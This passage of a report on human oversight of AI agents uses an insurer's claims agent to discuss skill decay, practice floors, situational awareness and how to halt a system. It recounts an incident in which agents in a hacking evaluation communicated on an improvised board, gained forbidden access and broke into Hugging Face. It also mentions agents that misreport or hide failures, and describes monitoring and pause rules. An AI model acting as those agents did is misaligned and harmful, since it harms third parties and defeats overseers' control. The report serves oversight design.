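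These figures depend on several assumptions. Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration, and a period has no fixed length, so ten periods could mean ten weeks or ten quarters. In the model, everyone knows at once that the checker has failed, and new training takes effect in the next period. If a real checker silently stopped recognising one type of bad claim, people would keep relying on it until somebody noticed. The model also assumes that people and checkers can substitute for each other. If a better checker made expert interpretation more useful, for example by pointing to odd claims that only an experienced handler could explain, the organisation might keep more skill.

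The result seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' finding that the skill a firm wants does not depend on how good the AI is when it works. But the workers in their model are only a fallback, while in Gan and Gan's model people also catch errors alongside a working checker, and a better checker takes over that part of their job. So if the insurer justifies its practice budget by the everyday errors reviewers catch, every improvement in the agent or its checker will weaken the case for practice.

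The average availability that vendors often quote isn't enough to decide how much skill to keep. Gan and Gan compare two patterns of failure in which the checker is down 20% of the time. If each period's outcome is independent of the last, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 on their scale whether or not the checker is working. If failures persist, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. So an organisation that faces rare, long outages has less reason to build skill beforehand and more reason to rebuild it quickly once an outage starts.

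One remedy is to require a minimum level of skill at all times, whatever the expected savings from cutting it. In the simulation, requiring that people be able to detect half of all errors whenever the checker fails adds nothing to total cost with the weak or intermediate checker, because organisations using those checkers already have enough skill. With the strong checker, it adds about 15% to a much lower total cost. The rule also works without an estimate of how often the checker will fail. But organisations that bear little of the harm will resist it. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps only enough skill to detect 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%.

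### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

If an insurer lets practice lapse and trains people only once the agent fails, it must rely on its existing skill until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan show this with simple arithmetic. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. It must get through the present decision and the next three on the skill it already has.

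If an organisation needs a skill level of 1, starts with exactly 1 and keeps 90% of its skill each period, it has 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left at the end, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to count, the organisation must start with the required level divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1.

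The insurer therefore needs more spare skill when training takes longer. Suppose it loses 3% of its skill a month through forgetting and departures. If a new claims handler takes six months to become useful, the insurer needs about 16% more skill than the minimum on the day of the halt. If training takes a year, it needs about 40% more.

The same delay would change the simulation, where the detection rate of the organisation with the strong checker recovers from 21.5% to 36.2% in a single period because training takes effect at once. If training took four periods to take effect, and nobody learned anything from the manual work meanwhile, the rate would instead fall to about 18% by the fourth period.

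The insurer can keep a smaller buffer if some trainees are already partway through, because they count once they qualify. In the four-period example, if trainees who add 0.2 qualify two periods after the failure, the starting requirement falls from 1.372 to about 1.125. Settling claims by hand all day during a halt may also reduce the buffer needed by restoring reviewers' skill, though the extra work could make more of them leave.

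Reviewers can also flag more doubtful cases for a while. In the simulation, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5% raises the strong-checker organisation's detection at first failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. A fifth of the insurer's sound claims would then have to wait for a second look, which the insurer could tolerate for a few days if it had enough staff to review them.

### Practice floors in nuclear power and aviation

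In some industries, regulators set a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent hands-on work that a person needs to count as ready.

*Conditions of licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators of American nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of full-time work. An operator who falls below this minimum must complete 40 hours of shift work under the direction of a licensed operator, in the position they will return to, including a full tour of the plant and all the required handover procedures. The plant must certify this before the operator resumes the job.

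Besides working shifts, operators must take written examinations and annual operating tests that identify where they need retraining, according to the requalification rules reproduced on FindLaw, a legal reference site. Gan and Gan add that operators must practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where needed. An operator could work seven quiet shifts in a quarter without handling a fault. Working shifts probably preserves knowledge of the plant and its routines, while practising abnormal events preserves the ability to handle faults.

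The required minimum of practice is much lower for airline pilots. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires a pilot serving on an American airliner to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, in the preceding 90 days. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, pilots who lapse must requalify under a check airman, an experienced pilot who examines others. The session must include an engine failure at the speed beyond which the crew must continue the takeoff, and an instrument approach in the poorest conditions the rules allow.

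Requiring three landings in 90 days protects a pilot's ability to land, but a minimum that counts one activity may do little for other skills. The Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested were working airline pilots and presumably met this minimum or a similar one, yet many of their worst errors came in navigating without the flight computer and recognising faulty instruments. Similarly, if an insurer required reviewers to handle 60 claims a month unaided, they could meet the target with 60 cracked windscreens and get no practice on other kinds of claim.

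Aviation also shows that a regulator that recommends practice without tracking it may not know whether its advice is followed. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include more flying by hand in ordinary flights and training. A joint government-industry working group made a similar recommendation later that year. In 2016 the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying by hand, and was poorly placed to find out how often they did it.

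The insurer can avoid this problem cheaply by having its claims software record whether a reviewer entered a settlement before opening the agent's decision, how difficult the claim was, and how long it took.

Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules for any team that checks automated work: a minimum volume of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people must be able to detect rather than on hours. For the insurer, three unaided claims a day, or about 60 a month, is a starting guess to revise after reviewers take an unaided test. A reviewer back from a long leave might settle 80 claims beside a colleague, which at half an hour each would match the reactor operators' 40 hours.

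### Live claims, closed files and days without the agent

The insurer also has to choose what kind of practice to count. Reviewers could settle live claims, train on a simulator or work for whole periods without the AI, and each option preserves somewhat different skills.

Nuclear regulators gradually came to accept simulators in place of the real plant. Industry and the public had once objected to relying on simulators because the technology was uncertain and few plants had their own (Federal Register, 2001). In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required every operating test to include a simulation facility, but licence applicants still had to make five significant changes to reactivity or power on the actual plant. By 1999, after 12 years of experience with simulators, NRC staff thought applicants could make those changes on a simulator that faithfully reproduced the specific plant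 and ran approved scenarios (NRC, 1999). The Code of Federal Regulations now allows this, but requires a plant to keep testing its simulator's performance for as long as it uses it and to correct any discrepancies.

Operators must still meet the quarterly minimum through real work, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines actively performing an operator's functions as holding a position on the shift crew that requires a licence. Regulators therefore accept the simulator for rare and dangerous events but want operators on real shifts often enough to know their plant.

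Claims reviewers could also practise on the closed files that trainees could settle as exercises, using them as a simulator. No customer is waiting, and a mistake does no harm. A trainer can choose difficult cases, including burst pipes and disputed liability, and repeat them until reviewers recognise the pattern. Closed files go out of date, so trainers could check every few months that they still resemble current claims and add recent ones, as an equivalent of the nuclear fidelity test.

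Live claims keep reviewers familiar with current prices and products, and with how customers describe damage. But if 20 reviewers each settled three live claims a day and their decisions were final, they would add about six wrong settlements a day, using the earlier accuracy figures of 95% for the agent and 85% for reviewers. Having the agent settle the same claims in parallel and using its answers avoids this. Reviewers may try less hard when they know their answers won't count, though, so someone should go through the cases where they and the agent disagreed with them.

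Days without the agent are the only option in which people practise running the work as well as judging single cases. They have to handle the queue, ring customers, pass difficult claims to each other and make payments. But people are much slower than the agent. Twenty reviewers who each settle 14 claims a day get through 280, less than 3% of the insurer's daily volume. The insurer could not switch the agent off everywhere, but it could do so for one small region that produces about 280 claims a day. At the same accuracy figures, that would add about 28 wrong settlements a day, and some customers would wait longer.

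| Form of practice | Main cost | What it keeps up | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's decisions | None beyond ordinary review | Familiarity with policies and current claims | Possibly most of the skill of settling a claim |
| Settling live claims before seeing the agent's answer | Reviewers' time | Judgement on current cases | Rare and difficult claims |
| Settling closed files | Reviewers' time and the upkeep of the files | Judgement on chosen difficult cases | Recent changes, unless the insurer updates the files |
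| Days without the agent | Slower payments and more errors | Speed, teamwork and the use of payment systems | Rare claims that do not arise that day |

Singh and colleagues list similar measures that organisations already use, including AI-free settings and rules that make workers commit to a judgement before they consult AI. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

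The cheapest way for the insurer to start is probably to have reviewers commit to a judgement before seeing the agent's answer, because this turns existing review into practice. The mixed review plan already has people read 80 claims a day in depth. Shared among 20 reviewers, that is four claims each, or two hours of a seven-hour day. If reviewers judge all four this way, they get more unaided practice than the 20% the formula gives with its illustrative rates, and the insurer pays for few extra hours.

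Most of the 80 would be simple, because they are drawn at random from what customers send in. The insurer could also give each reviewer two or three difficult closed files a week, and occasionally run one region without the agent for a day.

Beginners need more unaided practice than experienced reviewers because they have to build their skills, not just maintain them. Singh and colleagues mention that some institutions require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. If 15% of a team of 20 leaves each year, the insurer has to train three new reviewers annually. Six months of unaided work for each would take one and a half full-time posts, or 7.5% of the team's time, plus the time of the experienced colleagues who teach them. This training time would not appear in the ordinary review budget, so managers could easily cut it without any immediate effect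 on existing reviewers.

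## Keeping reviewers informed about what the system is doing

Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers has kept up her practice and can still settle a burst-pipe claim from the file alone as well as ever. On Monday morning a colleague tells her that the agent may be refusing genuine claims and asks whether to stop it. She does not know that engineers changed the agent's settings on Friday, that pipes burst across two counties in a hard frost over the weekend, or how many customers have already received refusal letters. Until she finds out, her skill is of little use. She lacks situational knowledge, an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing, in what conditions and with what effects. This knowledge can go out of date in a weekend, much faster than unaided skill, which probably takes months to fade.

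### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been watching an automated system often struggle to take over when it fails, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, an early kind of AI program that applies rules taken from human specialists. When the expert system failed, people who understood the situation poorly took longer to make decisions. How much understanding they had lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people watched the program work things out instead of doing it themselves.

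If they are right, the insurer can't solve the problem just by showing reviewers more information, because reviewers also have to do something with it. A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate levels of automation, in which the person and the computer share the task, to keep people involved. These experiments used simpler programs than today's agents, and a failure that people knew about, whereas the insurer's reviewers may have to detect a failure themselves.

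Research on self-driving cars gives a better idea of how long people need to take over. Some cars let the driver stop watching the road until the car asks for help. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, compared average take-over times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at something else. When the average was longer, individual times also varied more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some drivers could have taken much longer than these averages, and that the analysis covered how fast people took over, not how well.

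People can take over from an automated system quickly without being aware of what is happening around them. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports that response times in earlier studies ranged from 3 to 20 seconds, and that people need more time to interpret a scene than to see it. In its own study, 97 people in driving simulators watched films, played Tetris, read or pretended to eat popcorn for a few minutes before the car prompted them to take over. People using phones often took over quickly but carried on with what they were doing while they drove. Few people checked their mirrors, and some took longer than the ten seconds that the rules for one approved system allow. The instruction to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe" was vague, which may explain some of this.

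A claims reviewer could make the same mistake by starting on the first file in the queue as soon as the agent stops, without asking which of the claims closed over the weekend are also wrong. She would not know the extent of the problem or which customers it will reach next.

The driving figures are a poor guide to how long the reviewer needs, because a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, while the state of the insurer's business is spread over thousands of files. Bainbridge's control-room operators, who came in up to half an hour early, are a closer comparison, though they had only one plant to understand.

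### Too many steps to follow

An AI agent does far more between human checks than those plants did. Suppose the insurer's agent logs 30 steps for each claim, such as opening the policy or comparing an estimate with past prices, for a total of 300,000 entries a day. At five seconds an entry, reading them would take about 417 hours, or about three working days for a team of 20. If the agent works evenly round the clock, it settles nearly 27,000 claims between five o'clock on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning.

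Mitchell and colleagues add that the record an overseer would need is scattered across the agent's written reasoning, tool choices, changes of plan and exchanges with other software, and that parts of it can change or disappear. A simple question, such as why the agent dropped a step, may be impossible to answer in practice. When several agents share a job, one may fail to pass on something another needs. If one agent described the photographs and another decided the claims, the first could correctly record six different kitchens without the second ever receiving that description, and each agent's log would look normal.

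### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers have more experience supervising agents than any other profession, so the best evidence comes from them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most used coding agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

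The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Most never read its reasoning as it went along. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that was taking unusually long. Afterwards they had to review code they had not written, and one spent "quite a bit of time" trying to change a font size. If they asked the agent for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, in case it had altered something else.

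To cope, they relied on shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know, and one of them released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is fair given how much the agents produce. But none of them works well against a novel failure. Tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for. The insurer's agent could follow its plan exactly, including the step "check for duplicates", and still refuse five genuine claims. People who trust the agent most where they know least are unlikely to notice when conditions have changed.

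One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Most participants worked for one well-resourced company, and they gave their agents small tasks, which made watching less necessary. Agents that run for hours may need more attention, or developers may watch them even less.

*Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for coding agents whose freedom to act can vary, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Twelve worried that they were losing their understanding of the code, and 13 feared subtle bugs that pass review. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey did not measure whether anyone's understanding had declined.

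Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from millions of interactions to show how people's behaviour changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that people interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

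Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. That is plausible, but a rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching closely. Anthropic had its model Claude sort the reasons for interrupting, and 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the errors that users failed to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who chose to keep using the tool, presumably because it works for them.

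The interviews and the usage data are more consistent than they first appear. At an interruption rate of 9%, about nine turns in ten run without interruption, and a developer who interrupts only because a run is taking too long would count toward that 9% without having followed the work. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the user usually sees a result soon. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

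People were also less involved in more complex work. In Anthropic's data from other companies' use of its models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of the most complex. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That may help with ambiguous requests, but in the burst-pipe case every detail the agent compared had matched, so it would have had no reason to ask.

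### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that shows what its staff noticed and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
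| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious network scanning. Staff trace it to a hacking evaluation whose agents use a message board. The on-call team advises that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy agent activity brings down the internal service that hosts the board. Staff find signs that an intruder gained administrator control, take the service offline and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume. |
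| 11 to 13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the evaluation. They begin stopping it five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. |
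| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using that family of models. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. |
| 29 July | Staff find another saved copy from the same family, still in light use, and shut it down. |

Before the break-in, staff treated each symptom as a separate fault. Network scanning may not look alarming in a hacking test. The July outage led to repairs, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. Some staff had known about the message board since May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

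Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert, which was triggered by the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not their attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI discovered the connection. OpenAI staff found some stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already cancelled two while dealing with the intrusion.

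The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, and the break-in began on a Saturday. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing, so this may be a coincidence. But an insurer whose agent works at weekends should check who would see an alert on a Sunday.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened, so the claim is weak evidence that it would catch the next novel failure. Also, an alert did reach people on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and they decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI is now working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, but the people who answered on 27 June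 needed to know more about what the alert meant.

The shutdown also depended on situational knowledge, because staff can't stop a copy they don't know about. OpenAI took six days from the alert to stop all training and use of the main model, and four more to find the last copy. The insurer might run its claims agent in a phone app, a call-centre tool and a broker's website, so it should keep a current list of everywhere the agent runs.

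OpenAI's account focuses on the alerts that turned out to matter, so it is easy to judge the staff who handled them unfairly. They may have been dealing with many other alerts that led nowhere.

### Deciding what reviewers see

The easiest way for the insurer to follow the agent's work is to read the agent's own summaries, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can misreport what they did or hide failures. They suggest checking summaries against the raw action logs. A program could do this for every claim overnight and flag, for example, a reported phone call to a customer that doesn't appear in the log.

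That check would not have found the burst-pipe error. A summary such as "closed as duplicate, same address, date and cause" is accurate but leaves out that the claims came from six policies, so someone has to read the records it leaves out. For the 80 claims a day that reviewers read in depth, reading the 30 log entries for each claim would add two and a half minutes a claim, or three hours and twenty minutes a day for the whole team. Reviewers should open these records before the summary, for the same reason they should settle a claim before seeing the agent's answer.

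Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task. Their main concerns are fatigue and overreliance, but rotation should also keep reviewers informed. If four of the insurer's 20 reviewers spent each week settling live claims by hand, they would hear about new bumper prices from garages and about the frost from customers. Each reviewer would do this one week in five, which would also give them the suggested amount of unaided practice. However, a reviewer who returns after a week away has lost track of what the agent is doing, and the same happens at every handover when long periods of oversight are split into shifts.

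A daily meeting could make up for some of that loss. Fifteen minutes for 20 people takes five staff hours, a tenth of the 50 hours a day set aside for review. It should cover what engineers have changed in the agent, what has changed in the outside world, and which odd cases nobody has explained. Reading out a list could easily become a ritual, like the operators' logs that Bainbridge described. Reviewers would find it harder to stop paying attention if a different one each day had to explain an odd claim from the raw file and answer colleagues' questions. This idea rests on only one person's account, that of the developer who read every line because colleagues would ask about it.

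Different signals should go to different people, because if all 20 reviewers got every false alarm from the automatic monitors, they would soon stop reading the alerts. Technical alerts can go to engineers, and unusual refusal counts to reviewers. But anything that remains unexplained should go on one shared list, and a named person should check it for patterns.

A rough calculation shows what that person adds. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance in any given week that the agent has developed a new systemic flaw. In the week of the frost, complaints staff notice more letters from blocks of flats, the finance team sees spending on home claims fall, a reviewer records a strange duplicate closure, and an engineer sees more of the agent's runs ending early. Suppose each of these signals is three times as likely if there is a flaw. Someone who knows of only one signal should put the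 chance of a flaw at about 3%, and can reasonably carry on working. Someone who knows of all four should triple the odds of 1 to 99 four times, which gives 81 to 99, or a 45% chance.

This assumes that the signals are independent. If the frost could explain several of them without any flaw in the agent, together they are much weaker evidence, so the named person should first look for an innocent shared cause. It would also help to require that when two unexplained incidents within a month involve the same system, someone examines them together. At OpenAI, the network scanning of 27 June and the outage that staff investigated on 5 July involved the same internal service, so this rule would have required someone to examine them together six days before the break-in.

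The named person should not be the manager whose savings target depends on the agent running. Mitchell and colleagues call this role separation, which means keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits when the agent's work goes through. The person also needs a deputy for weekends and holidays, and time to investigate. Reviewers would need ten hours to read 20 files in depth to check a suspected pattern, and if the chance of a flaw is 45%, slightly more than half of these searches would find nothing wrong.

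## Making sure people can stop the system and return to another way of working

In the week of the frost, the person who tracks the insurer's unexplained incidents puts the chance of a systemic flaw at 45%. That estimate can help the households with refusal letters only if somebody can act on it. They could reject one of the agent's decisions, halt the agent, or reverse course by settling claims another way and repairing the harm already done. An organisation can have any one of these powers without the other two.

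### Rejecting, halting and reversing

A reviewer who overturns one burst-pipe refusal helps one family, but the agent keeps refusing others. In the earlier example of a random sample, reviewers caught about one in every 200 bad decisions, so correcting those would have repaired half a percent of the damage.

Halting the agent prevents further bad refusals, but 10,000 new claims still arrive the next day, and 20 reviewers can settle only about 280 of them. Gaube and colleagues list halting a process among the ordinary ways to intervene. They distinguish this from handover, in which people take over from a failing system and must know the situation well enough to do so safely.

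Stopping the agent also doesn't correct the mistakes it has already made. Suppose that each day for 60 days it correctly closed 50 claims as duplicates and wrongly closed ten others. The insurer would have 3,600 closed files to check, 600 of them wrong. At half an hour each, all 20 reviewers would need nearly 13 days to read them and could settle no new claims in that time. Searching for closures that matched claims from different policies would leave fewer files to read, but only if the agent's log included the policy numbers. By then, some families will have borrowed money for a new kitchen or given up on their claims.

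The insurer could also have a good manual team but no reliable way to stop the agent. If the team began settling claims while a copy of the agent was still running in the phone app, the insurer would pay some customers twice.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, people at Knight Capital, a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, saw a failure but had no agreed way to halt it. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

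In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers in Knight's automatic order router and missed the eighth. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on 1 August some customer orders triggered it. The function did not register when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending out share orders. The router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

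When the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit either, so anyone watching had to know it already. Starting at about 8 a.m., 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 e-mails about an error that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

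The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse by triggering the old function on those servers too.

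In that repair, people tried to reverse course before stopping the router and before they knew what was wrong. If they had disconnected the router first, a mistaken diagnosis would have delayed the repair, and customers could have used other brokers in the meantime. Knight could also have built an automatic stop for the router. One of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit.

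### Fixing the threshold beforehand

Knight's staff could see billions of dollars in trades going wrong. The insurer's named person knows only the probability that something is wrong, and has to weigh it against the certain cost of stopping the agent.

Suppose that stopping the agent from handling home claims for a day costs €60,000 in overtime, complaints and unchecked payments, or €30 for each of 2,000 claims. The systemic flaw in the earlier example cost €120 million over a year, or about €330,000 a day. A day's halt is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 60,000 / 330,000, or about 18%. At 45%, the insurer should stop the agent. At 3%, the estimate after a single odd signal, it should keep the agent running and read some files.

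If the manager who has to order the halt counts only the quarter of the damage that falls on the insurer, a halt is worthwhile only above a probability of about 73%, so the same 45% becomes a reason to wait. The manager also has personal reasons to wait, because everyone will know who caused the backlog if the agent turns out to be sound, while nobody can point to the refusals that the halt prevented if it was flawed. This argument rests on incentives, which are strong, because there is little direct evidence on how often people with the right to stop a profitable system decline to use it.

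If the insurer sets the threshold before a frost, staff won't have to argue about it during one. The insurer can also make halts smaller, so people need less evidence to order one. The table assumes that while the agent is off, the insurer pays the nine in ten claims that fall below a modest sum without checking them.

| What stops | Trigger | Who may order it | Files a day for people |
|---|---|---|---|
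| Closing claims as duplicates | More than 406 closures in a week, against the usual 350 | Any reviewer | About 60 |
| All decisions on home claims | Chance of a systemic flaw above 18% | The named person or the deputy | About 200 |
| The whole agent | The fault appears outside home claims, or nobody can say how far it extends | The named person or the deputy | About 1,000 |

The figure of 406 is three standard deviations above the usual count. If the burst-pipe error added ten closures a day, the count would have about a three in four chance of passing 406 in the first full week. If the insurer watched 40 such counts this way, chance alone would trigger a halt about every four months, which seems tolerable when the halt only sends 60 files a day to people.

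The last column also shows how large the fallback operation has to be. Twenty reviewers can handle the first two halts. For the third, the insurer would need about 50 more claims handlers, presumably from an outside firm under a contract signed beforehand. Without that contract, the insurer could halt the whole agent but could not keep it off for long.

People also need to know how a mistaken halt will affect them. The insurer could budget €240,000 a year, or 6% of what it spends on the reserve, for four false halts of home claims. A manager who spends that budget has done nothing wrong, and an auditor who finds it untouched for three years should ask why. Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it, and should require approval from someone whose savings target does not depend on the agent.

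Fixed triggers detect only the problems someone thought to measure. A reviewer who reads six refusals from one building and finds them absurd should be able to pause duplicate closures regardless of the weekly total, and explain the decision afterwards.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a fixed rule of this kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it works:

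1. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and its available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system bringing concerning activity to light.
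3. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and pause. The rule covers training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers almost all tool use by Astra, a model whose hacking abilities may be critical. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

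Press accounts differ on whether people or software pause a run. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the teams must pause it, which matches OpenAI's text. A September article in Fortune (2026) described an automatic pause and added that Anthropic said it had built a similar tool. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that people pause the run and that fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems is still an "end goal". The difference matters because a rule that relies on the paged teams fails if nobody responds, for example overnight on a weekend. Hugging Face addresses that part of the problem by making sure that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

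The main benefit of the rule is that it reverses the burden of proof. The network scanning behind the 27 June alert was real, so the staff who let the hacking evaluation continue could not have shown that the alert was false. If the new rule had applied and the alert had received the highest priority, they would have had to pause the evaluation two weeks before the break-in. On 19 July, the rule would have allowed them 30 minutes instead of five and a half hours.

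When monitors can recognise a failure, a pause by default strengthens the authority of the people on call, because they no longer have to persuade anyone to stop a valuable training run. But a novel failure may never trigger the pause, since the monitors must first classify it as severe. People therefore still need a separate right to halt a run when no alert has sounded. That right could weaken in practice if colleagues start to treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

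Pausing by default also means that people spend less time deciding whether to stop and more time deciding whether to restart, and they may come to approve restarts without really checking. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a serious breach, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of sound runs. Only about 8% of the pauses would be justified, and a responder who cleared every alert without looking would be right about 92% of the time. OpenAI describes a monitor for its users' own sessions that can pause the work and alert the user, who can continue if the alarm was false. A user who has seen 20 false alarms will probably click through the next one, as people do with repeated permission requests. Requiring a conclusive reason, as the rule for OpenAI's staff does, is a better safeguard, provided that somebody later reads the reasons.

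OpenAI has also shown that it can stop expensive work. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Many of Astra's workloads were to stay paused until they met a new security standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and that a fixed delay misses the point. The same principle is sound for the insurer, since a halt that ends after 24 hours whatever the reviewers have found will often end too early. But Axios notes that nothing guarantees AI companies will take enough time, and that market pressure will be one of the deciding factors.

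### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

Stopping is a safe default for a training run or an hour of insurance claims processing, but not for an electricity grid, where a shutdown is itself a disaster that an attacker may be trying to cause.

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into the computers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine remotely opened circuit breakers and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports that the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. The attackers then made recovery harder by wiping computers, corrupting the devices that connected substations to the control network, and scheduling backup power supplies to disconnect. The American team that visited Ukraine relied on interviews with company staff and could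 not independently examine the technical evidence.

SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the attack disconnected 30 substations for three hours at Kyivoblenergo, one of the distributors, and that operators had to switch to manual mode. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, confirms that operators had to restore the substations on site.

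Knight needed a way to halt its system, and could have managed without a fallback for a few hours. The Ukrainian distributors did not have to decide whether to halt, because the attackers had already cut the power. They had a fallback because the equipment still worked by hand, and there were people who could reach it and knew what to do. The case is not evidence about how well people notice hidden failures, since a power cut affecting 225,000 customers is obvious. It also involved no AI, and resetting a circuit breaker is simpler than correcting a wrongly refused claim.

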